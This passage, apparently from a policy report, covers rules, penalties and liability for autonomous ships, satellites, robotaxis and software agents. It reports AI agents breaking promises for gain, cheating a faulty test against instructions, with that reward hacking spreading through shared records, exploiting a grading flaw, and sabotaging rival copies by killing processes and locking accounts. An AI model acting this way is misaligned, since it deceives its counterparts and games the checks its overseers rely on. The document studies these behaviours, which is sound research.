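Some agents do react this harshly. *When Agents Lie* (2026) cites earlier research in which GPT-4, now an old model, stopped cooperating for good after one bad round. But one defection is unlikely to destroy a convention that thousands of ships use. More realistically, only the victim retaliates. If an agent meets 100 others at random, 1 in 100 of its later encounters will be with that victim, so it takes 200 expected encounters, rather than two, to make defecting unprofitable. A public record of defections could bring the number down to two if everyone reads it and acts on it.

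A software agent can escape retaliation even from its victims by taking a new name after each defection. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes AI agents as entering markets with "no reputation to lose" and points out that owners can copy or repurpose them at will. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that reputation also requires accurate monitoring and patient players. Two large satellite fleets that meet every week satisfy these conditions much better than two cargo ships that may never meet again.

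Retaliation is also dangerous in traffic. A crew must still avoid hitting a ship that cheated last month, so the penalty usually has to come from outside the encounter.

### Taking advantage of cautious machines

*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) applies similar reasoning to city streets. Pedestrians usually yield to cars even when they have the right of way, because they would be hurt worse in a collision and the driver may be drunk or distracted. They can count on a driverless car to stop, so they can step out whenever it has room to do so. Driverless cars might also cut in front of one another, each predicting that the other will brake.

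The evidence from robotaxis fits this theory but doesn't prove it. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, compared 706 cases of drivers cutting in ahead of a Waymo car with 3,172 cases of drivers cutting in ahead of a human-driven car. The median gap was 7.58 metres ahead of Waymo cars and 9.57 metres ahead of human-driven cars, and a similar difference remained when the researchers compared cars travelling at similar speeds.

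However, gaps under 5 metres were rarer ahead of Waymo cars (9.1% against 14.4%). The typical driver who cut in ahead of a Waymo was going 6.9 kilometres an hour faster than it and so pulling away, which makes a short gap less dangerous. Position data can't show whether these drivers were exploiting the car or had correctly judged that it would brake smoothly. The dataset dates from 2021, and Waymo has changed how its cars drive since then.

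Other evidence is more informative about motive. A driver in Austin, quoted in InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos*, says she goes first at stop signs even when a Waymo got there before her, because she knows it will stop. Passengers interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) complained that cautious driving made robotaxis easy to cut off. In a simulator study, *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), an autonomous car drove in ways meant to make people slow down or yield. This worked at first, but people passed the car more often by the end of the experiment.

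People may also feel less guilty about exploiting a machine. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans cooperated less with AI partners than with human ones, and felt bad about exploiting people but not machines. Participants in Japan treated the two alike. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), 1,152 people played the prisoner's dilemma after exchanging messages with their partners. They cooperated more with AI agents that aimed to be fair and occasionally broke a promise than with AI agents that always cooperated. Both experiments used economic games between strangers, with no risk of a crash.

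Owners can respond by making their agents less timid. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), a Waymo manager says the company has been making its cars "confidently assertive" because overly passive cars disrupt busy streets. The manager does not mention exploitation. The same article describes a Waymo making an illegal U-turn in front of police, who could not ticket it because California law at the time did not allow citations for driverless cars.

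A stand-on agent can be assertive within the rules by keeping its right of way until the last safe moment instead of yielding at the first sign of trouble. That would defeat a defector that is only testing whether it will yield, but a determined one would still win.

### False claims about ability

An agent can also avoid giving way by pretending it can't. A ship that has lost the ability to manoeuvre shows "not under command" signals, and others must keep clear of it. In CHIRP's *Not Not-Under-Command*, a report to a confidential maritime safety programme, a mariner describes drifting for a week off a Caribbean island while waiting for a berth. Many other drifting ships showed these signals as soon as they stopped their engines. When the mariner's ship drifted close to one and called it, the usual reply was "You move, I'm not under command".

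These ships were not disabled. British guidance from 2000 says a ship that has stopped its engines for reasons other than breakdown or necessary maintenance must still keep clear as an ordinary ship under power would. The few honest crews had to keep clear of all the others. CHIRP could not recall an accident report that named the practice as a factor, so the main harm so far may be unfairness and confusion. The practice has lasted a long time. The Nautical Institute's *Misuse of NUC Signals* (2002) concerns the same practice off a crowded European port.

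Satellite operators are also tempted to understate how well their satellites can manoeuvre, because the more manoeuvrable satellite usually has to move. Dickey notes that the Space Safety Coalition tries to limit this with a technical definition of "minimally maneuverable". Tracking data can expose some false claims. If a satellite makes a large, quick burn in March, its operator cannot credibly claim in April that it can barely move, unless something has broken. A false claim is harder to detect if the satellite has never needed to make such a burn.

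### False plans and early commitments

An agent can easily announce one plan and follow another. A satellite operator might promise to move, wait until another operator has relied on the promise, and then stay put, forcing the other to make an emergency manoeuvre. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested nine leading language models in six games with groups of three to ten players. Each agent announced an action publicly and then chose one privately. The models readily broke their promises when it was in their interest.

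Listeners can catch some lies by comparing sources. In one of Anthropic's experiments, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so a false one would eventually contradict an honest one, but nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable. As the lying increased, the share of correct choices fell to about 62% for the weakest models, while the best, Claude Mythos 5, stayed near 85%. Satellite operators can similarly compare a published flight path with independent tracking, but this reveals a deviation only after the satellite has left its planned path.

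A true announcement can also be coercive. A give-way agent can force the stand-on agent to yield by irrevocably committing to hold its course. Hammond and colleagues warn that such commitments enable extortion as well as cooperation.

A right-of-way rule can be understood as deciding which agent may commit to its course. When SpaceX switched off a Starlink satellite's avoidance system at OneWeb's request, the commitment helped because OneWeb had already decided to move its own satellite. If the agent that is supposed to give way commits instead, that should count as a violation from the moment it commits, even if the other agent reacts in time to prevent a collision.

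### How cheating spread among AI teammates

Violations can also spread by example. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, fixing the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to get around the test and told agents to report a task they could not complete.

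Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Catching a cheat afterwards only partly stopped other agents from copying it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Warnings worked much better before a cheat was accepted. After an honest teammate's warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted.

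Vaid offers two explanations: acceptance works as permission, and the record supplies a method that works. Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. About 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model.

Google DeepMind saw similar behaviour when 100 agents worked together on 71 open problems. According to Import AI (2026), one agent found a flaw in the grading system, and a trick for exploiting it spread through a shared library and later through messages. Some agents were reluctant at first but adopted the trick under competitive pressure, while others objected.

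All these agents were teammates, so the 94% does not estimate how rivals would behave. Teammates could read the cheat's code, whereas a shipping company can see a rival's track but not its program. A cheat also did its teammates no direct harm, whereas the victim of a traffic violation has a reason to complain. Rivals, however, have a stronger motive to copy a profitable violation, because an owner whose agents always yield to defectors falls behind. Violations that visibly go unpunished probably weaken a rule among rivals too, and the ships off the Caribbean island may be an example.

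Anthropic's researchers tested something closer to rivalry by giving three copies of a model incompatible orders. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew at first about the others. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They killed each other's processes, locked each other's accounts and disguised their own code. With two older models, most of the 120 runs ended by force or without a settlement, but 98% of Mythos 5's runs ended in a truce. This suggests that some agents can settle a conflict without a referee, but every agent in a run was a copy of the same model. *When Agents Lie* points out that most tests of strategic behaviour share this limitation.

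### Telling a defector from an honest mistake

Passenger ships and larger cargo ships must carry AIS transponders (*Two-step dynamic obstacle avoidance*, 2023), and anyone with a receiver can record the positions they broadcast. Dietrich and colleagues' monitor could help identify encounters in this data, and investigators could then apply Lercher and colleagues' defector test.

One late turn proves little, because honest agents also make mistakes, but repeated failures are more convincing. Suppose an honest program fails to give way in 1 out of 100 encounters where it should, and a defector fails in 1 out of 5. An investigator who flags any program with at least three failures in 20 such encounters would catch about 79% of defectors and wrongly flag about 1 in 1,000 honest programs.

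If 50 ships run the same program, investigators can pool the ships' encounters and reach 20 much sooner than they could with one human crew. But an owner could update the program before a pattern becomes clear, so investigators also need to know which version each ship was running.

### What a defector can lose

A penalty can work even if two agents never meet again. If breaking a rule saves an agent one detour and others detect the violation with probability *q*, the penalty must be equivalent to at least 1/*q* detours to remove the expected gain. If they detect one violation in ten, the penalty must be equivalent to at least ten detours.

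| Remedy | Who can apply it | What a violator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | A ship's flag state, or the regulator of cars or aircraft | Permission to operate, or to operate in some places |
| Tamper-resistant logs | Regulators, investigators and insurers with a right to see them | The chance to hide or rewrite what happened |
| Public tracking | Anyone with the right receivers or sensors | Anonymity and reputation |
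| Port inspection | Officials of the country whose port the ship visits | Time, if they detain the ship |
| Insurance terms | The insurer | Money, through higher premiums, or cover altogether |
| Exclusion from a shared service | The service's operator or members | Bookings, data or customers |

Withdrawing permission is powerful because it can affect a whole fleet at once. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that California barred the company's robotaxis from freeways in November 2026 after a series of incidents, including one in which a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. The cars could still use local roads, which shows that a regulator can match the penalty to the problem. A flag state, the country where a ship is registered, has less power because an owner who dislikes its demands can register the ship elsewhere.

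Certifiers could also test for exploitation before a ship sails. They could simulate the same encounter twice, once with a stand-on ship that always dodges at the last moment and once with one that never does. If the program gives way only to the ship that never dodges, it is exploiting the other ship's willingness to dodge.

A log can record what a ship's track can't show, such as whether the program recognised the encounter. To make the log hard to alter, the software can add a code to each entry, calculated from that entry and the previous code. Changing an old entry then invalidates every later code. The owner could still alter entries and recalculate all the codes, so the ship should regularly send its latest code to an outsider. Even then, the log can contain false data from a faulty sensor or a program that writes false entries.

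Port officials can't see how a ship behaved in mid-ocean, so they depend on logs and tracks. But detention delays a ship far longer than giving way does, so it can deter violations even if few lead to it. If giving way takes five minutes and detention lasts a day, a ship that breaks the rule loses time on average when more than 1 violation in 288 leads to detention. Satellites and software agents never call at a port, so this remedy works only for ships.

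An insurer can charge more for a program with a bad record, as it would for a driver, without proving that any particular manoeuvre was deliberate. This depends on owners needing insurance and on insurers seeing comparable data. Without comparable data, an owner whose program has a bad record can switch to an insurer that checks records less carefully.

Exclusion suits marketplaces, where a seller can close a rule-breaker's account without endangering anybody. It is a poor penalty for satellite operators, because withholding collision warnings from one operator would put everyone else's satellites at risk. A drone traffic service could partly exclude an operator by taking away its right to book airspace early while still requiring it to share its flight plans.

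Excluding a software agent accomplishes little if its owner can return under a new name. A marketplace could require a deposit from each new agent and keep it after a proven violation. If the marketplace detects one violation in ten, a deposit worth ten times the gain from a violation would make cheating unprofitable, even if nobody ever recognises the agent again. The deposit would also keep out honest owners who can't afford to tie up the money.

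## Who pays when coordination fails

Penalties can deter an owner from breaking a rule, but they don't pay for repairs to a ship that the owner's agent hit. Liability law determines who bears that loss, which also affects how much incentive owners and manufacturers have to take care. The basic liability rules for collisions at sea are more than a century old.

### Dividing the loss between two ships

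The Collision Convention of 1910 divides the cost of a collision according to fault. If only one ship is at fault, its owner pays for all the damage. If both are at fault, each owner pays in proportion to its ship's fault, or equally if the court can't tell how the faults compare. If the collision was an accident or its cause remains in doubt, each owner bears its own loss. Most maritime nations follow these rules, through legislation or court decisions, according to Rares's *The Collision Convention 1910*. The convention's English text is in the UK Treaty Series' *International Conventions for the Unification of Certain Rules of Law* (1913).

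Suppose a collision causes $6 million of damage to ship A and $4 million to ship B, and a court finds A 70% at fault and B 30%. A owes B 70% of $4 million, or $2.8 million. B owes A 30% of $6 million, or $1.8 million. A therefore pays B the difference, $1 million, and bears $7 million of the $10 million total.

The same percentages apply to cargo. If goods on ship A are damaged, their owner can recover only 30% of the loss from B's owner, and any claim for the rest depends on the contract with A's owner. Injured people and the families of the dead can claim the full amount from the owner of either ship at fault, and the two owners then divide the cost between themselves.

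Article 13 of the *Convention for the Unification of Certain Rules of Law* (1910), reproduced by the Admiralty & Maritime Law Guide, also covers damage that one ship causes another by a manoeuvre or by breaking the regulations, even if the two never collide. A ship that breaks the rules and forces a stand-on ship to swerve onto a sandbank can therefore owe damages.

Comité Maritime International (2024), an association of maritime lawyers, explains that another convention lets shipowners limit their liability to an amount based on the ship's tonnage. Shipyards and equipment manufacturers have no such limit.

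### The *Ever Smart* and the *Alexandra 1*

The UK Supreme Court's *Evergreen Marine (UK) Limited (Appellant) v Nautical Challenge Ltd (Respondent)* (2021) describes a collision between two ships at night in February 2015, outside the port of Jebel Ali in the United Arab Emirates. The *Ever Smart*, a large container ship, was leaving port through a narrow channel. The *Alexandra 1*, a loaded oil tanker, was moving very slowly outside the entrance while it waited for a pilot. The ships could see each other for about 23 minutes, and their bearings from each other hardly changed.

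The *Alexandra 1* had the container ship *Ever Smart* on its starboard side, so it had to give way if the crossing rule applied. It never turned away. Its master overheard a radio conversation between the port and a tug, mistook the tug for the *Ever Smart*, and concluded that the container ship was about to turn to port. *Nautical Challenge Ltd v Evergreen Marine (UK) Ltd* (Teare, 2022) records that this made no sense to the master, who didn't ask about it. The *Ever Smart* had meanwhile strayed to the wrong side of the channel. It sped up after dropping its pilot, and nobody on board kept a look-out in the six minutes before the collision.

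Port controllers had advised the tanker *Alexandra 1* to enter once the *Ever Smart* was clear, and the *Ever Smart*'s master later reported expecting the ships to pass port to port. Neither the controllers nor the master seems to have thought of the tanker as a give-way ship that should already have turned away.

The trial judge and the Court of Appeal held that the rule for narrow channels displaced the crossing rule, and that the crossing rule wouldn't have applied anyway because the tanker was not on a steady course. They put 80% of the blame on the *Ever Smart*.

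The Supreme Court disagreed on both points. It reasoned that a crew can measure another ship's bearing with a compass but may not be able to tell whether that ship is holding a steady course. The channel rule applies only when an approaching ship is lining up to enter, and the *Alexandra 1* was still waiting. The court also rejected the argument by the tanker's lawyers that good seamanship could fill any gap, because it is safer for two crews to know which ship must keep clear than for each to take some unspecified sensible action without knowing what the other will do.

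The case then went back to the trial judge, who had to quantify "early and substantial action". The tanker's lawyers said a turn four or five minutes before the collision would have been enough. Two experienced mariners advising the court said 15 minutes. The judge settled on about 13, and accepted that the tanker should have planned to pass at least 0.3 nautical miles away.

The tanker's lawyers also argued that two courts had misunderstood the crossing rule, as the tanker's master might have. The judge, who had misunderstood it himself at the first trial, refused to reduce the tanker's share of the blame for that reason. He did take into account the port's instructions and the tanker's very low speed.

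When English courts divide liability for a collision, they weigh both how much each ship's fault contributed to the damage and how blameworthy it was. Blameworthiness became an established factor only in the mid-1960s, more than 50 years after Parliament introduced proportional shares, according to Teare's *Apportionment of Liability for Damage Caused by Two or More Vessels*. In the collision between the *Ever Smart* and the *Alexandra 1*, the *Ever Smart*'s speed had made the damage much worse, and the judge called its lack of a look-out gross. After hesitating between 75:25 and 70:30, he assigned 70% of the liability to the *Ever Smart* and 30% to the *Alexandra 1*.

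The tanker's loss was $9.31 million and the container ship's was $2.53 million. Before interest and legal costs, the *Ever Smart*'s side therefore owed about $5.76 million, roughly $1.2 million less than the $6.94 million it would have owed under the original division. It had taken six years to establish that the crossing rule applied.

### Why fault is hard to prove in orbit

The Liability Convention of 1972 sets two standards for damage by space objects. A state that launches an object is liable for any damage the object does on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, even if no one was careless. When the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, Canada claimed 6 million Canadian dollars and the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million. But when one satellite damages another in orbit, the state that launched the first is liable only if it, or someone it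 is responsible for, was at fault.

States bear this liability even when companies own the satellites. A "launching state" can be the one that launches the satellite, pays for the launch, or provides the territory or launch site. A company whose satellite is hit has to persuade a government to claim for it. If talks don't settle the claim within a year, either side can ask for a claims commission, but its decision is binding only if both sides have agreed that it will be.

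The Convention doesn't define fault. This mattered on 10 February 2009, when Iridium 33, a working American communications satellite, and Cosmos 2251, a dead Russian military one, collided about 790 kilometres above Siberia. The collision produced around 2,000 pieces of debris large enough to track.

Neither government made a claim, and each could have disputed fault. If the United States had blamed Russia for leaving a dead satellite in a busy orbit, Russia could have answered that it launched the satellite in 1993, and that the UN's guidelines on limiting debris dated from 2007 and were voluntary. If Russia had argued that only Iridium's satellite could move, the United States could have answered that Iridium was receiving about 400 reports a week of objects due to pass within 5 kilometres of its satellites, and that a public forecast had put this miss at 584 metres. No rule required the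 company to screen for close approaches or to move at any particular level of risk. Russia had also launched the American satellite, so it was arguably a launching state for both.

Under the Space Safety Coalition's table, Iridium's satellite would now be the one that should move. This would help a claims commission only if it also knew what forecast risk of collision should have prompted a manoeuvre. A company that ignored a warning of a 1 in 1,000 chance of collision would look careless under any threshold in use today. Iridium had no such warning, so a duty to screen properly for collisions might have mattered more than a right-of-way rule.

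Liability can also discourage operators from sharing information. An operator that publishes a wrong flight path can be sued over it, whereas one that publishes nothing may look blameless if no rule requires it to publish. CMS proposes protecting operators that disclose data in good faith. That seems sensible if operators must make reasonable checks on their data to qualify. Otherwise the protection would also cover the badly understated margins of error that SpaceX has found in other operators' files.

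### Two reasonable programs and one collision

In the earlier example, two ships meet nearly head-on, each about 7 degrees off the other's starboard bow. A's program treats the meeting as head-on and turns 15 degrees to starboard, while B's program does not and holds its course. If they collide, with the same damage as before, the losses depend on the court's finding. The table shows by how much, in millions of dollars.

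| Finding | A finally bears | B finally bears | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither at fault, or cause in doubt | 6 | 4 | None |
| Both at fault, shares unclear | 5 | 5 | B pays A 1 |
| A 70% at fault, B 30% | 7 | 3 | A pays B 1 |
| Only B at fault | 0 | 10 | B pays A 6 |

The *Ever Smart* case suggests that a reasonable reading of the rules is a weak defence. A court decides afterwards which reading was correct, and a ship that acted on a different reading is at fault even if judges once accepted it. In the encounter between A and B, a court could blame B for not assuming a head-on meeting when in doubt, and A for making a turn too small for B to notice easily.

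It is less clear who would be at fault for the ship's error. Traditionally, the owner is liable for the crew's negligence. The Comité Maritime International expects this to cover remote operators in most cases, but usually not software developers or shipyards, whose work the owner can't supervise in the same way. An owner who bought a certified ship and maintained it well may have done nothing wrong. The developer may also have followed good practice, since no regulation specifies the width of a head-on sector. The Comité warns that everyone involved might be able to show due care, leaving the victim without compensation. It starts from the principle that victims should be no worse off than if a conventional ship had hit them.

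Comité Maritime International's *Report of the CMI IWG Sub-Group on MASS and Collisions* (2025) suggests that a court need not find a careless human, because the 1910 Convention refers to the fault "of the vessel" without mentioning a person. The court could instead compare the ship's speed, course and turns with what a "reasonable MASS" (maritime autonomous surface ship) would have done. On this view, a programming error that nobody can pinpoint could still count as the ship's fault, and if both ships were at fault in unclear proportions, the court would split the loss equally between them.

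Judging a ship by what it does, whether a person or a program is steering, seems the best use of the existing law, because the other ship's crew can only respond to what it does. The sub-group generally thought the standard should not be much higher than for crewed ships. Some members pointed out that there will always be a human master, who should meet the usual standard when overseeing the navigation.

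The approach still needs a source for the standard. The sub-group thought the MASS Code might provide it, but the Code doesn't specify whether the sector should be 5 or 10 degrees, so A's and B's programs could both comply. There is also disagreement about accidents that begin outside the ship. If the satellite link to a remote operator fails, it isn't clear why the owner should be at fault. One view in the sub-group was that such failures could account for a large share of collisions involving autonomous ships.

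A country can't presume that the autonomous ship was to blame, because the 1910 Convention abolished legal presumptions of fault. A judge may still infer from a ship's strange behaviour that something on board was at fault. The data that the MASS Code requires ships to store would help, but the sub-group agreed that investigators will also need systems that can explain their decisions.

### Fault, strict liability and product liability

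Strict liability makes the owner pay for harm without proof of negligence. Product liability applies to the manufacturer, and in many countries it is also strict, so the claimant must prove a defect but not negligence.

| | Fault | Strict liability | Product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Each owner, in proportion to fault | The owner or operator of the agent | The manufacturer of the agent or a faulty part |
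| What the claimant must prove | Fault, damage and a link between them | Damage and that the agent caused it | A defect, damage and a link between them |
| What it encourages | Meeting the standard courts apply | Any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents | Safer design, testing and updates |

Suppose a better program would cost A's owner $40,000 a year and halve the yearly chance of the collision above, from 1% to 0.5%. It would prevent an average of $50,000 of damage a year, $30,000 to A and $20,000 to B. If courts don't regard sailing without the program as a fault, it saves A's owner only $30,000, so the owner won't buy it. If the owner has to pay for B's damage regardless of fault, the program saves the owner $50,000 and is worth buying. A fault rule would work equally well if courts treated sailing without the program as negligent, but they would need to know that the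 program existed and was worth its price.

Strict liability is attractive when nobody has settled on the right precautions. It also suits cases where victims could do little to protect themselves. International Maritime Organization conventions already use it for oil pollution, wreck removal and harm to passengers.

Strict liability, which makes owners pay for damage regardless of fault, works less well when two autonomous ships collide. Suppose A's ship suffers 6 million in damage and B's suffers 4 million. If each owner must pay for the other's damage, A pays B 4 million and B pays A 6 million. The owners have swapped losses, and each has less reason to protect its own ship. A court could reduce each claim for the claimant's own carelessness, but it would then be assessing fault again.

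According to IMO's report on the May 2026 meeting, one state raised the possibility of strict (no-fault) liability for ships with higher levels of autonomy. It wanted the MASS Code's preamble to emphasise liability and reiterated its right to regulate the entry of such ships into its waters. Comité Maritime International's sub-group concluded that no-fault liability for collisions is incompatible with the 1910 Convention, so states that belong to the convention would have to amend it before adopting such a rule. Supporters argue that an owner who chooses a new technology should bear its risks. Opponents say this would punish owners for investing in ships that may be safer, and would be unfair when a crewed ship caused the collision.

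Insurers are moving faster than lawmakers. Hill Dickinson's *International Group confirms pooling arrangements for autonomous vessels* (2026) notes that the MASS Code doesn't address liability, but that the associations insuring most ocean-going ships announced in July how they would share claims involving autonomous ones. Cover can stay within the scheme when a remote operations centre is involved, but the centre's own liabilities fall outside it, so an owner who hires an outside company to steer its ships remotely will want to know who insures that company.

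### What the IMO and the European Union are doing

The IMO's Legal Committee adopted a revised work plan for autonomous ships in April 2026. LISCR (2026), which runs Liberia's ship registry, reports that the committee rejected a proposal to set up a working group at its next session because it wanted more progress on the Code first. The IMO adopted the Code a month later, which largely removes that reason for waiting. Unless the committee moves faster, a mandatory Code may take effect while courts are still working out who pays.

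The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product, whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud. Manufacturers can be liable for defects that arise through updates under their control. If a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown is likely.

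This would help a sailor injured in the collision between A and B, or the owner of a private yacht that one of them hit. It wouldn't help the shipowners recover the cost of their ships, because only individuals can claim and the Directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. It also doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as the price of a concert ticket that a shopping assistant bought by mistake.

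Proving a defect may be difficult too. Each program might be safe among ships that use the same head-on sector. The EU's Directive requires courts to consider the foreseeable effects of other products used together with the product, but two ships that meet may not count as being used together. Comité Maritime International notes that some product liability laws also excuse a manufacturer if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The Directive keeps this defence, though member states can restrict it.

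A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped companies as well as individuals bring claims based on fault. The European Commission proposed it in 2022. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. A company that loses money because of another company's agent must still rely mainly on contracts and national law.

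### Contracts made by software agents

The law is more settled on whether a program can bind its owner to a contract. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. The program isn't a party to the contract, so if Ana's assistant buys two concert seats, Ana owes the money.

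The same principle applies to what a company's program tells customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a chatbot that had wrongly told a passenger he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

It is harder to decide who pays when programs trade by mistake. In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, caused programs to trade ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades and was sued by B2C2, the trading firm whose program had made the profit. Quoine argued that the mistake made the contracts void. Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that the relevant knowledge was that of the person who had programmed B2C2's software. B2C2 won because the programmer had not set the software's prices to exploit a known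 mistake.

That test suits software that follows fixed instructions. A language model may accept an offer that its developers never imagined, so a court can learn little from what they knew when they built it. The UN trade law commission's 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can choose to enact, uses a different test. A party can't rely on an action by the other side's system if the other side couldn't reasonably have expected the action and the party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected. If a shopping assistant had paid the millions that Amazon sellers once asked for *The Making of a Fly*, the seller would have struggled to keep the money under this rule.

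None of this gives Ben a claim when Ana's assistant gets the last seats. The two have no contract with each other, and buying something first is not a legal wrong. A marketplace could change that by making every user accept common rules on holds, cancellations and ties.

Yacht racing offers a useful precedent. In 1894 the *Satanita* broke a sailing rule at a regatta on the Clyde and sank the *Valkyrie*. Both owners had entered under club rules that made a rule-breaker liable for all damages. In *Clarke v Dunraven* (1897), the House of Lords held that the owners had made a contract with each other by entering the race, so the *Satanita*'s owner couldn't use the ordinary limit on a shipowner's liability. A marketplace could bind strangers' agents in much the same way, provided it knew who owned them.

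### Can liability create the missing rule?

Courts can develop a standard of care without a detailed rule. After a collision outside Jebel Ali, the judge could work out from the ships' tracks and the mariners' advice that a tanker should have turned 13 minutes earlier, though nobody had specified that time in advance. Many such decisions may together show owners roughly how much care to take.

Courts clarify the rules slowly. Clark and Shour (2021), in *UK Supreme Court clarifies the applicability of the Crossing Rules*, note that almost half a century had passed since the country's highest court last heard a collision appeal. Many disputes settle privately, and the *Ever Smart* judge doubted the value of comparing collisions because the facts always differ. A developer can't safely copy the 13-minute figure from his judgment into a program for open water. By the time a court has ruled on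 a program, its developer may have replaced it several times.

Liability for carelessness works less well without a shared convention. If no rule sets the side for passing, a ship that turns right is no more careless than one that turns left. A court could declare after a collision that everyone should keep right, but it would be blaming one owner for guessing wrong. Liability works at sea partly because the COLREGs already assign each ship's role. The Iridium case shows how little it can do when there is no agreement on who should screen for collisions, who should move and at what level of risk.

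Strict liability could push owners to agree on a convention, because fewer collisions would save them all money. But each would want the others to bear the cost of switching, and small owners might have no say. Insurers that share large claims are better placed to start, since they gain from fewer collisions whichever of their members is to blame. They could require the same head-on sector in every program they cover, without waiting for a court to decide whether 5 or 10 degrees was reasonable.
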